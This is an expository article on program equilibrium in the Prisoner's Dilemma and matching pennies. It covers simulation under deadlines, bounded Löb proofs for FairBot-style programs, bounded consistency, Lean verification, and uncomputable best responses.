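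The result completes the following table of payoffs, which holds for large k (the row program's payoff comes first):

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k | CupodBot_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot_k** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **CupodBot_k** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Two CupodBots defect against each other, and FairBot_k earns at least as much as CupodBot_k against all four opponents in the table. Many readers of Critch and colleagues had expected CupodBot_k to reach mutual cooperation more easily, because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt.

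## Predicting an opponent by running it under a time limit

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, which requires no understanding of the opponent's code. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out, this works even if the opponent is a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. The simplest version runs the opponent on its own source code and copies the move that comes out:

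```
def MimicBot(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, MimicBot.source)
```

MimicBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld explains that MimicBot would be a good choice if the players submitted their programs one after the other. A second player who has seen MimicBot earns 2 by submitting CooperateBot and only 1 by submitting DefectBot.

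If both players submit MimicBot, the two programs run each other forever, as Howard warned. Each copy needs the next copy's output before it can return its own, and the chain of copies has no end. This happens even though mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with two programs that copy each other.

### What a deadline changes

Suppose the rules give every program T steps to output a move, and a program that misses the deadline counts as defecting. Computation before the deadline does not reduce a player's payoff, although it does in some other games. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows for a default move of this kind. Filan entered a contest between short JavaScript programs in which the penalty was harsher, and the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long.

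If a program must decide within T steps, anyone can find out whether it cooperates with a given opponent by running it for T steps. Whether it cooperates with every opponent is also decidable. It can read at most T symbols of an opponent's code in T steps, so an observer only has to test it against every text of up to T symbols. The number of such texts is finite, but testing them all is infeasible for any realistic T. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because whether a program cooperates within T steps depends on its speed as well as its output.

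The deadline doesn't help two MimicBots. Both run out of time, count as defecting, and earn 1 each. Letting each program set its own timer doesn't help much either. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post, describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the move if there is one, and defects otherwise. BudgetBot defects even against an exact copy of itself. The simulated copy also allows one second for its own simulation but starts its timer slightly later, so the outer program always times out first.

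### The contrarian program with a deadline

An observer with plenty of time can predict any program that has a deadline. But a predictor fast enough for the players to use will make mistakes, because an opponent can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Let P be a program that reads two programs' texts and predicts whether the first will cooperate with the second within T steps. The contrarian program now looks like this:

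```
def B(opponent_source):
    if P(B.source, opponent_source) == "C":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Suppose P takes t steps to make its prediction about B, and B needs another c steps to obtain its own text and reverse the answer. B then moves after t + c steps. If t + c is at most T, B meets the deadline and P is wrong. So a P that is right about every program must take more than T − c steps on B. For example, if T is 1,000,000 and c is 1,000, P needs more than 999,000 steps.

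Running the opponent for T steps always gives the right answer, and it takes T steps plus some overhead for the simulation. By the contrarian argument, no method that is always right can be much faster on every opponent. A clever predictor can still save time on many of them. For example, it can quickly recognize that DefectBot will defect, however large T is.

A fixed T leaves a loophole. B contains all of P, so if P is an enormous table of precomputed answers, B may not even have time to copy its own text. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, closes the loophole by letting the time limit grow with the length of the input. P's length is constant, so it stops mattering once the inputs are long enough.

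The theorem is that programs with more time can solve more problems. For any ordinary time limit f(n), where n is the length of the input, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in roughly f(n) × log f(n) steps, but not in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n). For instance, some problems can be solved in about n² steps but not in about n. The proof uses a contrarian program with a clock, and the extra factor of log f(n) is the overhead of simulating another machine while counting its steps.

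### Writing the deadline in binary

How hard it is to predict a program with a deadline also depends on how one measures difficulty. Computer scientists usually compare the number of steps a method takes with the length of its input. For the question "does this program halt within T steps?", the input includes T written in binary, which is short even when T is huge. Writing 2^100 takes only 101 binary digits, but a computer that simulated a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to run a program for that many steps.

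This question is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial such as n² or n³. "Complete" means that the question belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. The translation is simple:

1. Take a program that solves the other problem in at most 2^p(n) steps.
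2. Change it so that it halts if the answer is yes and runs forever if the answer is no.
3. Ask whether the new program halts within T steps, with T set slightly above 2^p(n). In binary, T has only about p(n) digits, so the question is quick to write down.

The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution. If the halting question could be answered in polynomial time, the translation would let us solve those problems in polynomial time too, so no polynomial-time method for it exists. NP-completeness would give a weaker result, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time solutions.

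If T is written as a row of T tally marks instead, the same question counts as easy. Running the program takes just as long, but the input is now at least T symbols long, so the number of steps is polynomial in its length. With binary, a tournament organiser can write a limit of 2^100 steps in a single line of the rules, and players will be unable in practice to predict some of the programs that meet it.

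### Matching pennies with equal and unequal deadlines

The effect of a deadline is easiest to see in matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and Mismatcher wins a dollar if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues use this game to show that two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly, even with unlimited computing power. If they did, each would choose the side that wins against the other's choice, so the two choices would have to be both the same and different.

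Suppose both programs have a deadline of 1,000,000 steps, and simulating one step of another program takes ten steps. Each program runs the other for as long as it can and plays heads if it gets no answer.

Matcher has time to simulate only 100,000 of Mismatcher's steps. In those steps, the simulated Mismatcher gets through 10,000 steps of its own simulation of Matcher, which gets through 1,000 steps of another Mismatcher, and so on. None of these simulations finishes, so both programs fall back on heads and Matcher wins. Mismatcher's author could have won by making tails the fallback, but then Matcher's author could have done the same. Choosing the fallback moves is therefore itself an ordinary game of matching pennies between the two authors.

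If Matcher has 100,000,000 steps and Mismatcher still has 1,000,000, Matcher can simulate Mismatcher's entire run in 10,000,000 steps, a tenth of its allowance. It can then copy the result and win every time, however clever Mismatcher's code is. The contrarian program doesn't work here, because Mismatcher can simulate only 100,000 of the more than 10,000,000 steps that Matcher takes.

Mismatcher's best defence is to toss a coin during the game. Matcher wins only half the time if it can't see the result. A formula that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value in the code wouldn't work, since Matcher could run the same formula.

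Matcher needs at least ten times Mismatcher's deadline to be sure of finishing the simulation, because simulating each step takes ten of its own. With only five times the deadline, Matcher could simulate 500,000 steps, so Mismatcher could avoid being predicted by idling for 600,000 steps before moving. This trick works only against opponents that run the code line by line. A program that analysed the code first might recognise the idle loop and skip it.

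In the Prisoner's Dilemma, extra time is less useful. Suppose both players submit programs that run the opponent for as long as they can, copy its move, and defect if they get no answer. With the same unequal deadlines, the slower program can't finish running the faster one, so it defects. The faster program predicts this and defects too, and both players earn 1. The faster program's player would have earned 2 by submitting CooperateBot, which the slower program could have finished running almost immediately. A player who wants cooperation from an opponent with little computing power may therefore do better with a program that the opponent can run quickly than with one that predicts well.

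### Stopping two programs from running each other

One way to prevent endless simulation is for each program to run its opponent against a slightly weaker version of itself:

```
def Countdown_3(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, Countdown_2.source)

def Countdown_2(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, Countdown_1.source)

def Countdown_1(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, Countdown_0.source)

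def Countdown_0(opponent_source):
    return "C"
```

When two copies of Countdown_3 meet, the chain reaches Countdown_0 after six nested runs. Countdown_0 cooperates, every program above it copies that move, and both players earn 2.

The opponent can tell which version it is facing. A program that defects against Countdown_3 and cooperates with everyone else earns 3, because Countdown_3 only checks how it treats Countdown_2. The post that describes BudgetBot points out the same problem with a program that tests opponents by running them against CooperateBot. An opponent can recognise the test and behave well only during it.

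A reader of *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests limiting the number of steps instead. Each program would start with a fixed allowance and have to give part of it to any program it runs. If programs always pass on half, an allowance of 1,000,000 falls below one step after twenty halvings, so the chain must end. The programs still need a rule for what to do when a simulation runs out of steps. If MimicBot defects, two MimicBots defect against each other. If it cooperates, two MimicBots cooperate, but a program that idles through 600,000 steps and then defects can exploit MimicBot. And if programs can see how many steps they have left, an opponent can again tell a test from the real game and defect only when it has its full allowance.

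The post's inspector tries to avoid nested simulation by editing the opponent's code. It replaces any step in which the opponent simulates the inspector with the answer "C", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. BudgetBot passes, because the edit removes the only step that could take too long. But in the real game BudgetBot has to run the inspector, and if this takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects while the inspector cooperates. Two inspectors also defect against each other, since neither contains a simulation to replace.

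A program can end the chain of simulations at random, without running the opponent against a weaker version of itself that the opponent could recognise. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent on its own unaltered text and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each nested run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chance that the chain continues beyond n runs is at most (1 − ε)^n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, there are 99 nested runs on average, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. An opponent that always defects earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε, which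 is no more than it would earn from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. With three players, each program has two opponents to run, and the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go, and by storing results so that no simulation is repeated.

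## Predicting an opponent by searching for proofs of limited length

Two programs that simulate each other will never finish unless something stops the chain of simulations. FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots can both find such a proof, by Löb's theorem from the 1950s, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Proof search works less well on opponents that cooperate because one of their own searches has failed. For some of these opponents, nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

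### Short proofs

A proof is a finite text in which every statement is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A statement φ is "provable in at most k symbols" if the proof system has a proof of φ no longer than k symbols.

Peano arithmetic is about whole numbers, but logicians can give every program and every proof a code number. Statements about programs and proofs then become statements about numbers, so Peano arithmetic can prove facts about its own proofs and about programs that search for them. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable" and □_k φ for "φ is provable in at most k symbols".

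### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. In symbols, with ⊢ for "the system proves":

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ

Löb's theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, yet Peano arithmetic can prove it only when it can already prove φ. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, the statement amounts to "Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction", which Peano arithmetic could prove only if it could also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

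Barasz and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate when there is no limit on proof length. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate", and let □φ mean that Peano arithmetic proves φ. If a proof of φ exists, both programs eventually find the proof they need and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this from their code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, so the FairBots cooperate.

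### A version with a budget

Real programs have to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016) therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, φ[k] is a statement that mentions a number k. Suppose that a single proof establishes, for every k above some starting point, that

□_k φ[k] → φ[k]

Then there is a threshold such that, for every k above it, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

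Critch's proof assumes that the system can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols (as binary notation does), and abbreviate long expressions. The system must also be able to check its own proofs efficiently, so that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, proving that this proof exists takes at most some fixed multiple of ℓ symbols. Duclaux and colleagues do without the abbreviations. They proved that checking a proof of ℓ symbols in their own system takes at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16, and this weaker bound is enough.

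For two copies of FairBot_k, let p_k be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". The argument then goes as follows:

1. FairBot_k checks every text of at most k symbols. If one of them is a proof of p_k, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. The system can verify this from the code for every k at once, so it proves □_k p_k → p_k.
2. Choose a budget g that is much smaller than k and grows only like a power of log k. Using the same trick that lets a program obtain its own source code, write a sentence L_k that means "if L_k has a proof of at most g symbols, then p_k".
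3. Suppose that L_k does have a proof of at most g symbols. The system can then prove that this proof exists. Combining that with L_k itself gives a proof of p_k. Because g is so small, the whole proof fits within k symbols once k is large.
4. By step 1, p_k is true if it has a proof that short. So if L_k has a proof of at most g symbols, then p_k is true. But this is exactly what L_k means, so the system has now proved L_k.
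5. That proof of L_k is the same for every k, except where it mentions k itself, and writing k takes only about log k symbols. For large k, the proof therefore fits within g symbols.
6. So L_k really does have a proof of at most g symbols, and the system can prove that it does. Together with L_k, this gives a proof of p_k of at most k symbols. Both copies of FairBot_k find a proof and cooperate.

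The argument needs a large k because part of the proof has a fixed length, whatever k is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the proof takes 5,000 symbols plus 20 for each binary digit of k. With k = 1,000, the proof doesn't fit within k symbols, and both programs defect. With k = 10,000, which has 14 binary digits, the proof takes 5,280 symbols and fits.

Löb's theorem can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program, DIMCID_k, that defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true if DIMCID_k defects, whatever the opponent does. A short proof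 that DIMCID_k defects would therefore make it defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies from this that such a proof exists.

### Opponents with long code

A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about a program generally has to include the program's code. A FairBot with a fixed budget of k = 10,000 symbols therefore can't prove anything about a typical program of 20,000 symbols, even if that program does nothing but cooperate.

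Critch's original FairBot_k therefore has a larger budget for longer opponents. It searches for proofs of up to k + G(n) symbols, where n is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function that the designer chooses. If G(n) is 10n, the budget for the 20,000-symbol opponent is 210,000 symbols.

Critch's cooperation theorem covers any two programs that cooperate whenever a proof of the other's cooperation exists within this allowance, provided the proof system can verify that they behave this way. Their code and their values of k can differ, as long as both values are above a threshold. Two programmers who had never met could write FairBots that cooperate with each other, whereas their CliqueBots would almost certainly defect against each other.

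### Objections to the proof

One criticism of the theorem, made by Stevens (2016) in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, is that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra "non-standard" numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. If the threshold were one of these, no real program could have a large enough budget. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by proving in ordinary mathematics that an ordinary whole number serves as the threshold, and their programs search for ordinary finite texts. The objection would matter if the theorem established the threshold's existence only inside Peano arithmetic.

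*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) is the journal version of this work. The 2016 abstract stresses that cooperation no longer depends on two programs having the same text. The 2019 abstract puts more emphasis on the programs being unexploitable, and suggests applying the bounded theorem to theorem provers and program verification software.

The published proof had a gap. Lionel Levine reports in *Math for AI safety* that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026. Levine mentions an "internal domination" condition and a "repaired" cooperation argument, but doesn't explain the condition.

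It probably concerns how fast the search limit grows. Critch's general theorem allows the limit to be any computable function f(k) that grows fast enough to allow for checking the short proofs in step 3. Step 3 takes place inside the proof system, so the system must be able to prove that f grows fast enough, and for some functions it can't. For example, let f(k) be 0 if k is the code number of a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and k otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, f(k) always equals k. If it contained a contradiction, it would have infinitely many proofs of one, and f(k) would keep dropping to 0. Proving that f eventually stays large would therefore prove consistency, which Peano arithmetic can't do.

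On this reading, the gap isn't a problem for FairBot_k, because its search limit is k and Peano arithmetic can easily prove that k outgrows any power of log k. Duclaux and colleagues have also proved in Lean that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for all large k.

### How large k has to be

These results show that a threshold exists but don't compute it. Suppose that a statement P has length |P| and that the system proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P. Levine's open problem is to find the smallest function F(k, |P|) such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols. A polynomial bound on F with explicit constants would let the argument give a specific proof length that is sufficient, rather than only show that one exists.

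Existing bounds are far too large to serve as practical limits. Leaving out constants, the degree-16 polynomial allows 100^16, or 10^32, symbols for checking a proof of 100 symbols. This is only an upper bound, and far fewer symbols may be needed. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, running the search, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Another open question is whether that k grows only polynomially as the programs' descriptions get longer.

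### The cost of certifying a failed search

A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, but a failed search produces nothing similar. One could prove that a search failed by checking every text of at most k symbols, but the record of those checks would be exponentially long in k. A shorter argument may exist, and it would be convenient if one always fitted within k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues use the following program to show that it doesn't:

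```
def AntiBot_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, AntiBot_k.source,
                    "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

AntiBot_k is a contrarian program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Suppose it plays against itself and such a proof exists. AntiBot_k would find the proof and cooperate, so the proof system would have proved a false statement. A sound system can't do this, so no such proof exists. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot_k defects.

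"AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols. Any certificate showing that the k-symbol search fails and which move the program then makes would prove this statement, so it must be longer than k symbols. A longer proof does exist, because writing out the check of every text of at most k symbols would provide one.

Swapping C and D in AntiBot_k's code gives a program that cooperates with everyone, although no proof of at most k symbols shows that it cooperates with itself. Because this program ignores its input, a few extra lines would turn a proof that it cooperates with a FairBot into a proof that it cooperates with itself. A FairBot with a budget slightly below k therefore can't prove that the program will cooperate with it, so the FairBot defects and earns 3, while the program earns 0.

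### A cooperator that FairBot_k may not recognise

For other opponents, it is an open question whether a short enough proof exists. CupodTrollBot_k, also from Duclaux and colleagues, cooperates with everyone except CupodBot_k:

```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, opponent_source,
                    "opponent is CupodBot_k"):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Against FairBot_k, CupodTrollBot_k searches for a proof of a false statement. The search fails, so CupodTrollBot_k cooperates for every k. But FairBot_k cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates, and any such proof has to establish that CupodTrollBot_k's own k-symbol search fails.

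The length of that proof depends on how hard it is to rule out short contradictions. If the proof system contained a contradiction that took far fewer than k symbols to derive, it could prove every statement, including "FairBot_k is CupodBot_k". CupodTrollBot_k would then find a proof of that statement and defect. So any proof that CupodTrollBot_k cooperates also proves that there is no such contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues calculate that if FairBot_k's proof fits within k symbols, the system can also prove, in slightly more than k symbols, that it has no contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols.

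Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove this for all n at once, but it can prove it for any particular n, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that any proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. If ε were 1/2, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols. This bound doesn't rule out a proof of fewer than a million symbols. Whether a proof of about n symbols exists is an open question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the "bounded consistency problem".

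The match between FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot_k therefore has two possible results:

| Does FairBot_k's proof fit within k symbols? | FairBot_k | CupodTrollBot_k | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | C | C | 2, 2 |
| No | D | C | 3, 0 |

The difficulty comes entirely from how CupodTrollBot_k is written. If the program instead compared the opponent's text directly with CupodBot_k's, it would make the same moves for large k, and FairBot_k could easily prove that the program cooperates with it.

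Duclaux and colleagues study 12 programs, which form 78 possible pairings, counting each program's match with itself. They determined the result of 69, and the other nine depend on whether certain proofs fit within the length limit. They assumed by default that the proofs don't fit, then repeated the analysis assuming that they do. They also simulated populations of eight of the programs, in which programs that earned more became more common. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation under the default assumption, compared with 959 under the opposite assumption. The other 41 were still defecting at the end.

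### PrudentBot and stronger proof systems

The same obstacle appeared in earlier work without limits on proof length. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The second condition lets PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot and earn 3 instead of the 2 that FairBot earns.

To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, so Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot's search fails without also proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore does this check in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

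In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper that bounded versions of their results "have yet to be proved". Critch had already proved a bounded result for FairBot, but the case of PrudentBot remained open. Duclaux and colleagues have now built PrudentBot_k, which runs both of its checks within k symbols in the same proof system. The outcome of its match with FairBot_k depends on bounded consistency. If the necessary proofs fit within the limit, both programs cooperate and earn 2 each. Otherwise, both defect and earn 1 each. A missing proof hurts both players in this match, but it would benefit FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot_k.

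Duclaux and colleagues write that programs with budgets cannot move to a stronger system, only to a larger budget. This is true in their framework, where every program uses the same system. Letting PrudentBot_k use a stronger system could make this check short, because "the original system is consistent" immediately implies Con(n) for every n. But other programs could then search in the stronger system too, and certifying that their searches fail would raise the same problem.

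### Checking the arguments by computer

The gap in Critch's proof and the mistake about DIMCID_k show that these arguments are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, including those that establish only how a match depends on an open question. The roughly 159,000 lines of code contain about 11,000 theorems and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models for most of the rest. About 96,000 of the lines deal with one ingredient of the bounded Löb theorem, how much work it takes to check a proof inside the system.

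Lean checks theorems about what the programs do, but nobody runs the programs' proof searches. Duclaux and colleagues remark that each search is finite but impractical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, for example, there are about 10^130 texts 100 symbols long.

A FairBot could save time by trying the most promising proofs first. It might then cooperate quickly with another FairBot, but before defecting it would still have to rule out every remaining candidate proof. If it stopped searching early, it might miss a proof of at most k symbols, and Step 1 of the argument for cooperation would fail because it relies on FairBot_k finding any such proof that exists.

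### Confidence before a proof is found

FairBot_k defects against an opponent whose cooperation it has almost proved, just as it does against DefectBot. A player could instead estimate how likely the opponent is to cooperate and revise the estimate as the search continues. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it believes.

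Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one way to assign such probabilities. As *Math for AI safety* describes it, the method sets a daily price for a share in every statement, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. A share in a true statement is worth 1, so a price of 0.9 expresses 90% confidence. The only condition on the prices is that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks a limited amount can make an unlimited profit.

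This condition can produce confidence in a statement long before its proof appears. Each statement "CupodTrollBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, is true and has a proof, even if the proof is much longer than k symbols. If the price of the k-th statement on day k always stayed below 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 0.1 in profit, and then buy a share in a later statement. Repeating this forever would produce an unlimited profit, so the price can't always stay below 0.9. The same reasoning works for any level below 1.

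A player could use these prices by cooperating whenever the price of "my opponent cooperates with me" is above 0.9. But the player could then be exploited, because a high price doesn't prove that the opponent will cooperate.

Logical induction also doesn't guarantee accurate prices by a deadline. The condition rules out unlimited profits over an unlimited time, but a wrong price on a single day gives traders only a limited profit. The prices could be badly wrong for the first million days and still satisfy the condition, so a player that has to move on day 100 may have a badly wrong price for its opponent.

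## Best responses that exist but cannot be computed

A player who could predict an opponent's move against any given program would still have to choose which program to submit. The ideal choice is a best response, a program that earns at least as much as any other against that opponent. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a best response exists to every opponent that always outputs a move, because the only possible payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and some program must earn the highest payoff achievable against that opponent. But no algorithm finds a best response to every opponent.

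### An opponent that rewards long programs

For any machine M, with its input already on its tape, a player can submit this program:

```
def B_M(opponent_source):
    if halts_within(M, len(opponent_source)):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The function `halts_within` runs M for a given number of steps and returns whether M halted. B_M cooperates with an opponent exactly when M halts within as many steps as the opponent's code has symbols. B_M always outputs a move, so anyone can find its move against a particular program by running B_M on that program's code.

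If M halts after, say, 5,000 steps, B_M cooperates with every program of at least 5,000 symbols, so a DefectBot padded with comments to that length earns 3. If M never halts, B_M defects against every program, and none earns more than 1. A payoff of 3 is therefore reachable if and only if M halts.

Now suppose that somebody has written `best_response(opponent_source)`, which always returns a best response. Anyone could use it to find out whether M halts:

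1. Write B_M and let X be the program that `best_response` returns for it.
2. Run M for as many steps as X has symbols.
3. If M halts in that time, the answer is yes.
4. If not, B_M defects against X, so X earns at most 1. Since X is a best response, no program earns 3, and M never halts.

This would solve the halting problem, so `best_response` can't exist.

Accepting a nearly best response doesn't make the problem computable. If M halts, the best possible payoff is 3, so any program whose payoff is within 1.9 of that gets at least 1.1. A program can get that much only if B_M cooperates with it, so the four steps above still work.

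For any particular M, DefectBot with enough padding is a best response. A player could keep trying longer versions, but would never know when to give up. No program can calculate a sufficient length from M, for the same reason that no program can calculate how long to wait before concluding that M will never halt.

A limit on program length removes the difficulty. If a tournament allows at most a million symbols, DefectBot padded to exactly a million is a best response to every B_M. This holds even if M needs more than a million steps, because then no permitted program can get B_M to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues allow only a finite set of programs, so a player could in principle run each one against the opponent and choose the one that earns the most.

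The same problem can arise in games without programs. In *Computational Playability of Backward Induction Solutions*, Tashiro constructed a two-stage game with computable payoffs and infinitely many possible moves for each player. Game theorists usually solve such games by working backwards from the last move. Tashiro proved that this game has such solutions, but that no algorithm can compute how to play them.

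### Playing the same opponent forever

In the one-shot game, some program is a best response to B_M, even if nobody can find it. If the players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, some opponents have best responses, but no program can play any of them.

In the repeated game, each player sees all the earlier moves but not the other player's code. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the game. It is computable if some program can carry it out. Most strategies are not computable, because there are far more strategies than programs. A player's overall payoff is its long-run average payoff per round. If that average never settles, the overall payoff is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

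Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed two computable opponents. One has no best response, and the other has a best response that no program can carry out. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that the second kind also exists when later rounds count for less than earlier ones. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, determined which two-player games have such opponents when players care about average payoffs. The example below applies their method to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

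### Questions with answers that an opponent can check

The opponent asks the player an endless series of questions that no program can always answer correctly. To write the questions, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider what happens when program n runs on the number n:

- If it halts and outputs 0, n belongs to the set A.
- If it halts and outputs anything else, n belongs to the set B.
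- If it never halts, n belongs to neither.

A and B are "recursively inseparable", a term that Dargaj and Simonsen take from the logician Raymond Smullyan. No program that always halts can output 1 for every number in A and 0 for every number in B, even if it may output either 1 or 0 for any other number.

The proof uses the contrarian trick again. Suppose a program S could do this, and let k be its number in the list. If S outputs 0 on input k, then k belongs to A, so S should have output 1. If S outputs 1 on input k, then k belongs to B, so S should have output 0.

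The game uses A and B rather than the halting problem because the opponent must be able to catch wrong answers. If the question were "does program n halt?", a player could answer yes every time, and the opponent could never confirm that any answer was wrong, since no amount of running a program shows that it will never halt. With A and B, every wrong answer is about a program that halts, so the opponent will eventually discover the mistake.

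### The opponent's code

Call the opponent Examiner. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test rounds, and round 2^n contains the question about n. The player answers with its move:

| Program n on input n | Right move in round 2^n |
|---|---|
| Halts and outputs 0 (n is in A) | C |
| Halts and outputs anything else (n is in B) | D |
| Never halts | Either |

Examiner doesn't know the right answer when it asks the question. After T rounds, it goes back over every test so far and runs program n on n for T − n steps, so it can discover a mistake long after the player made it:

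```
def Examiner(history):
    T = len(history)
    n = 1
    while 2**n <= T:
        output = run_for(T - n, program(n), n)
        if output == 0 and history[2**n] == "D":
            return "D"
        if output not in (0, None) and history[2**n] == "C":
            return "D"
        n = n + 1
    if defected_outside_tests(history):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Here `history[t]` is the player's move in round t, and `run_for` returns `None` if the program hasn't finished. Suppose program 5, on input 5, outputs 7 after 1,000 steps. The right move in round 32 was therefore D. If the player cooperated in that round, Examiner finds the mistake after round 1,005 and defects from round 1,006 onwards. The punishment is permanent because Examiner finds it again before every later move.

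Examiner also defects forever if the player ever defects outside the test rounds. It always halts and takes fairly little compute. In the first million rounds there are only 19 tests, each taking it fewer than a million steps.

### Why every program ends up with 1 or less

If some computable player never triggered the punishment, it would make the right move for every number in A or B. The player and Examiner are both programs, so a third program could take any n, simulate their game through round 2^n, and output 1 if the player cooperates in that round and 0 if it defects. This program would always halt and would separate A from B, which is impossible.

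Every computable player therefore eventually triggers the punishment. From then on the player earns at most 1 per round, so its long-run average is at most 1. DefectBot averages exactly 1, the most any program can achieve.

An uncomputable player could make the right move in every test and cooperate in all the other rounds. Examiner would then cooperate forever, and the player would earn 2 in each ordinary round. The player's long-run average would also be 2, because tests are too rare to affect it. The 19 tests in the first million rounds add at most 19 to the player's total. No strategy can earn a higher average, because a player who defects even once outside the tests averages at most 1 in the long run.

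Anyone can predict Examiner's next move by running its code on the history so far. But even with that code, no program can always work out whether a move it makes now will bring punishment later. Extra time between rounds doesn't help. The player could run program n for any length of time before round 2^n, but if the program was still running, the player would have to guess.

This works only if the two test moves differ. Dargaj and Simonsen's first construction chooses them by their payoffs, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma under that rule both moves are defection. The example here follows a later construction in the same work, which allows any two different moves and makes the tests increasingly rare.

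### Which games have such opponents

Examiner relies on its ability to reward and punish the player, and Dargaj and Simonsen show that this ability is what matters in general. Their condition uses the player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can impose on a player who knows the opponent's move and responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this payoff is 1.

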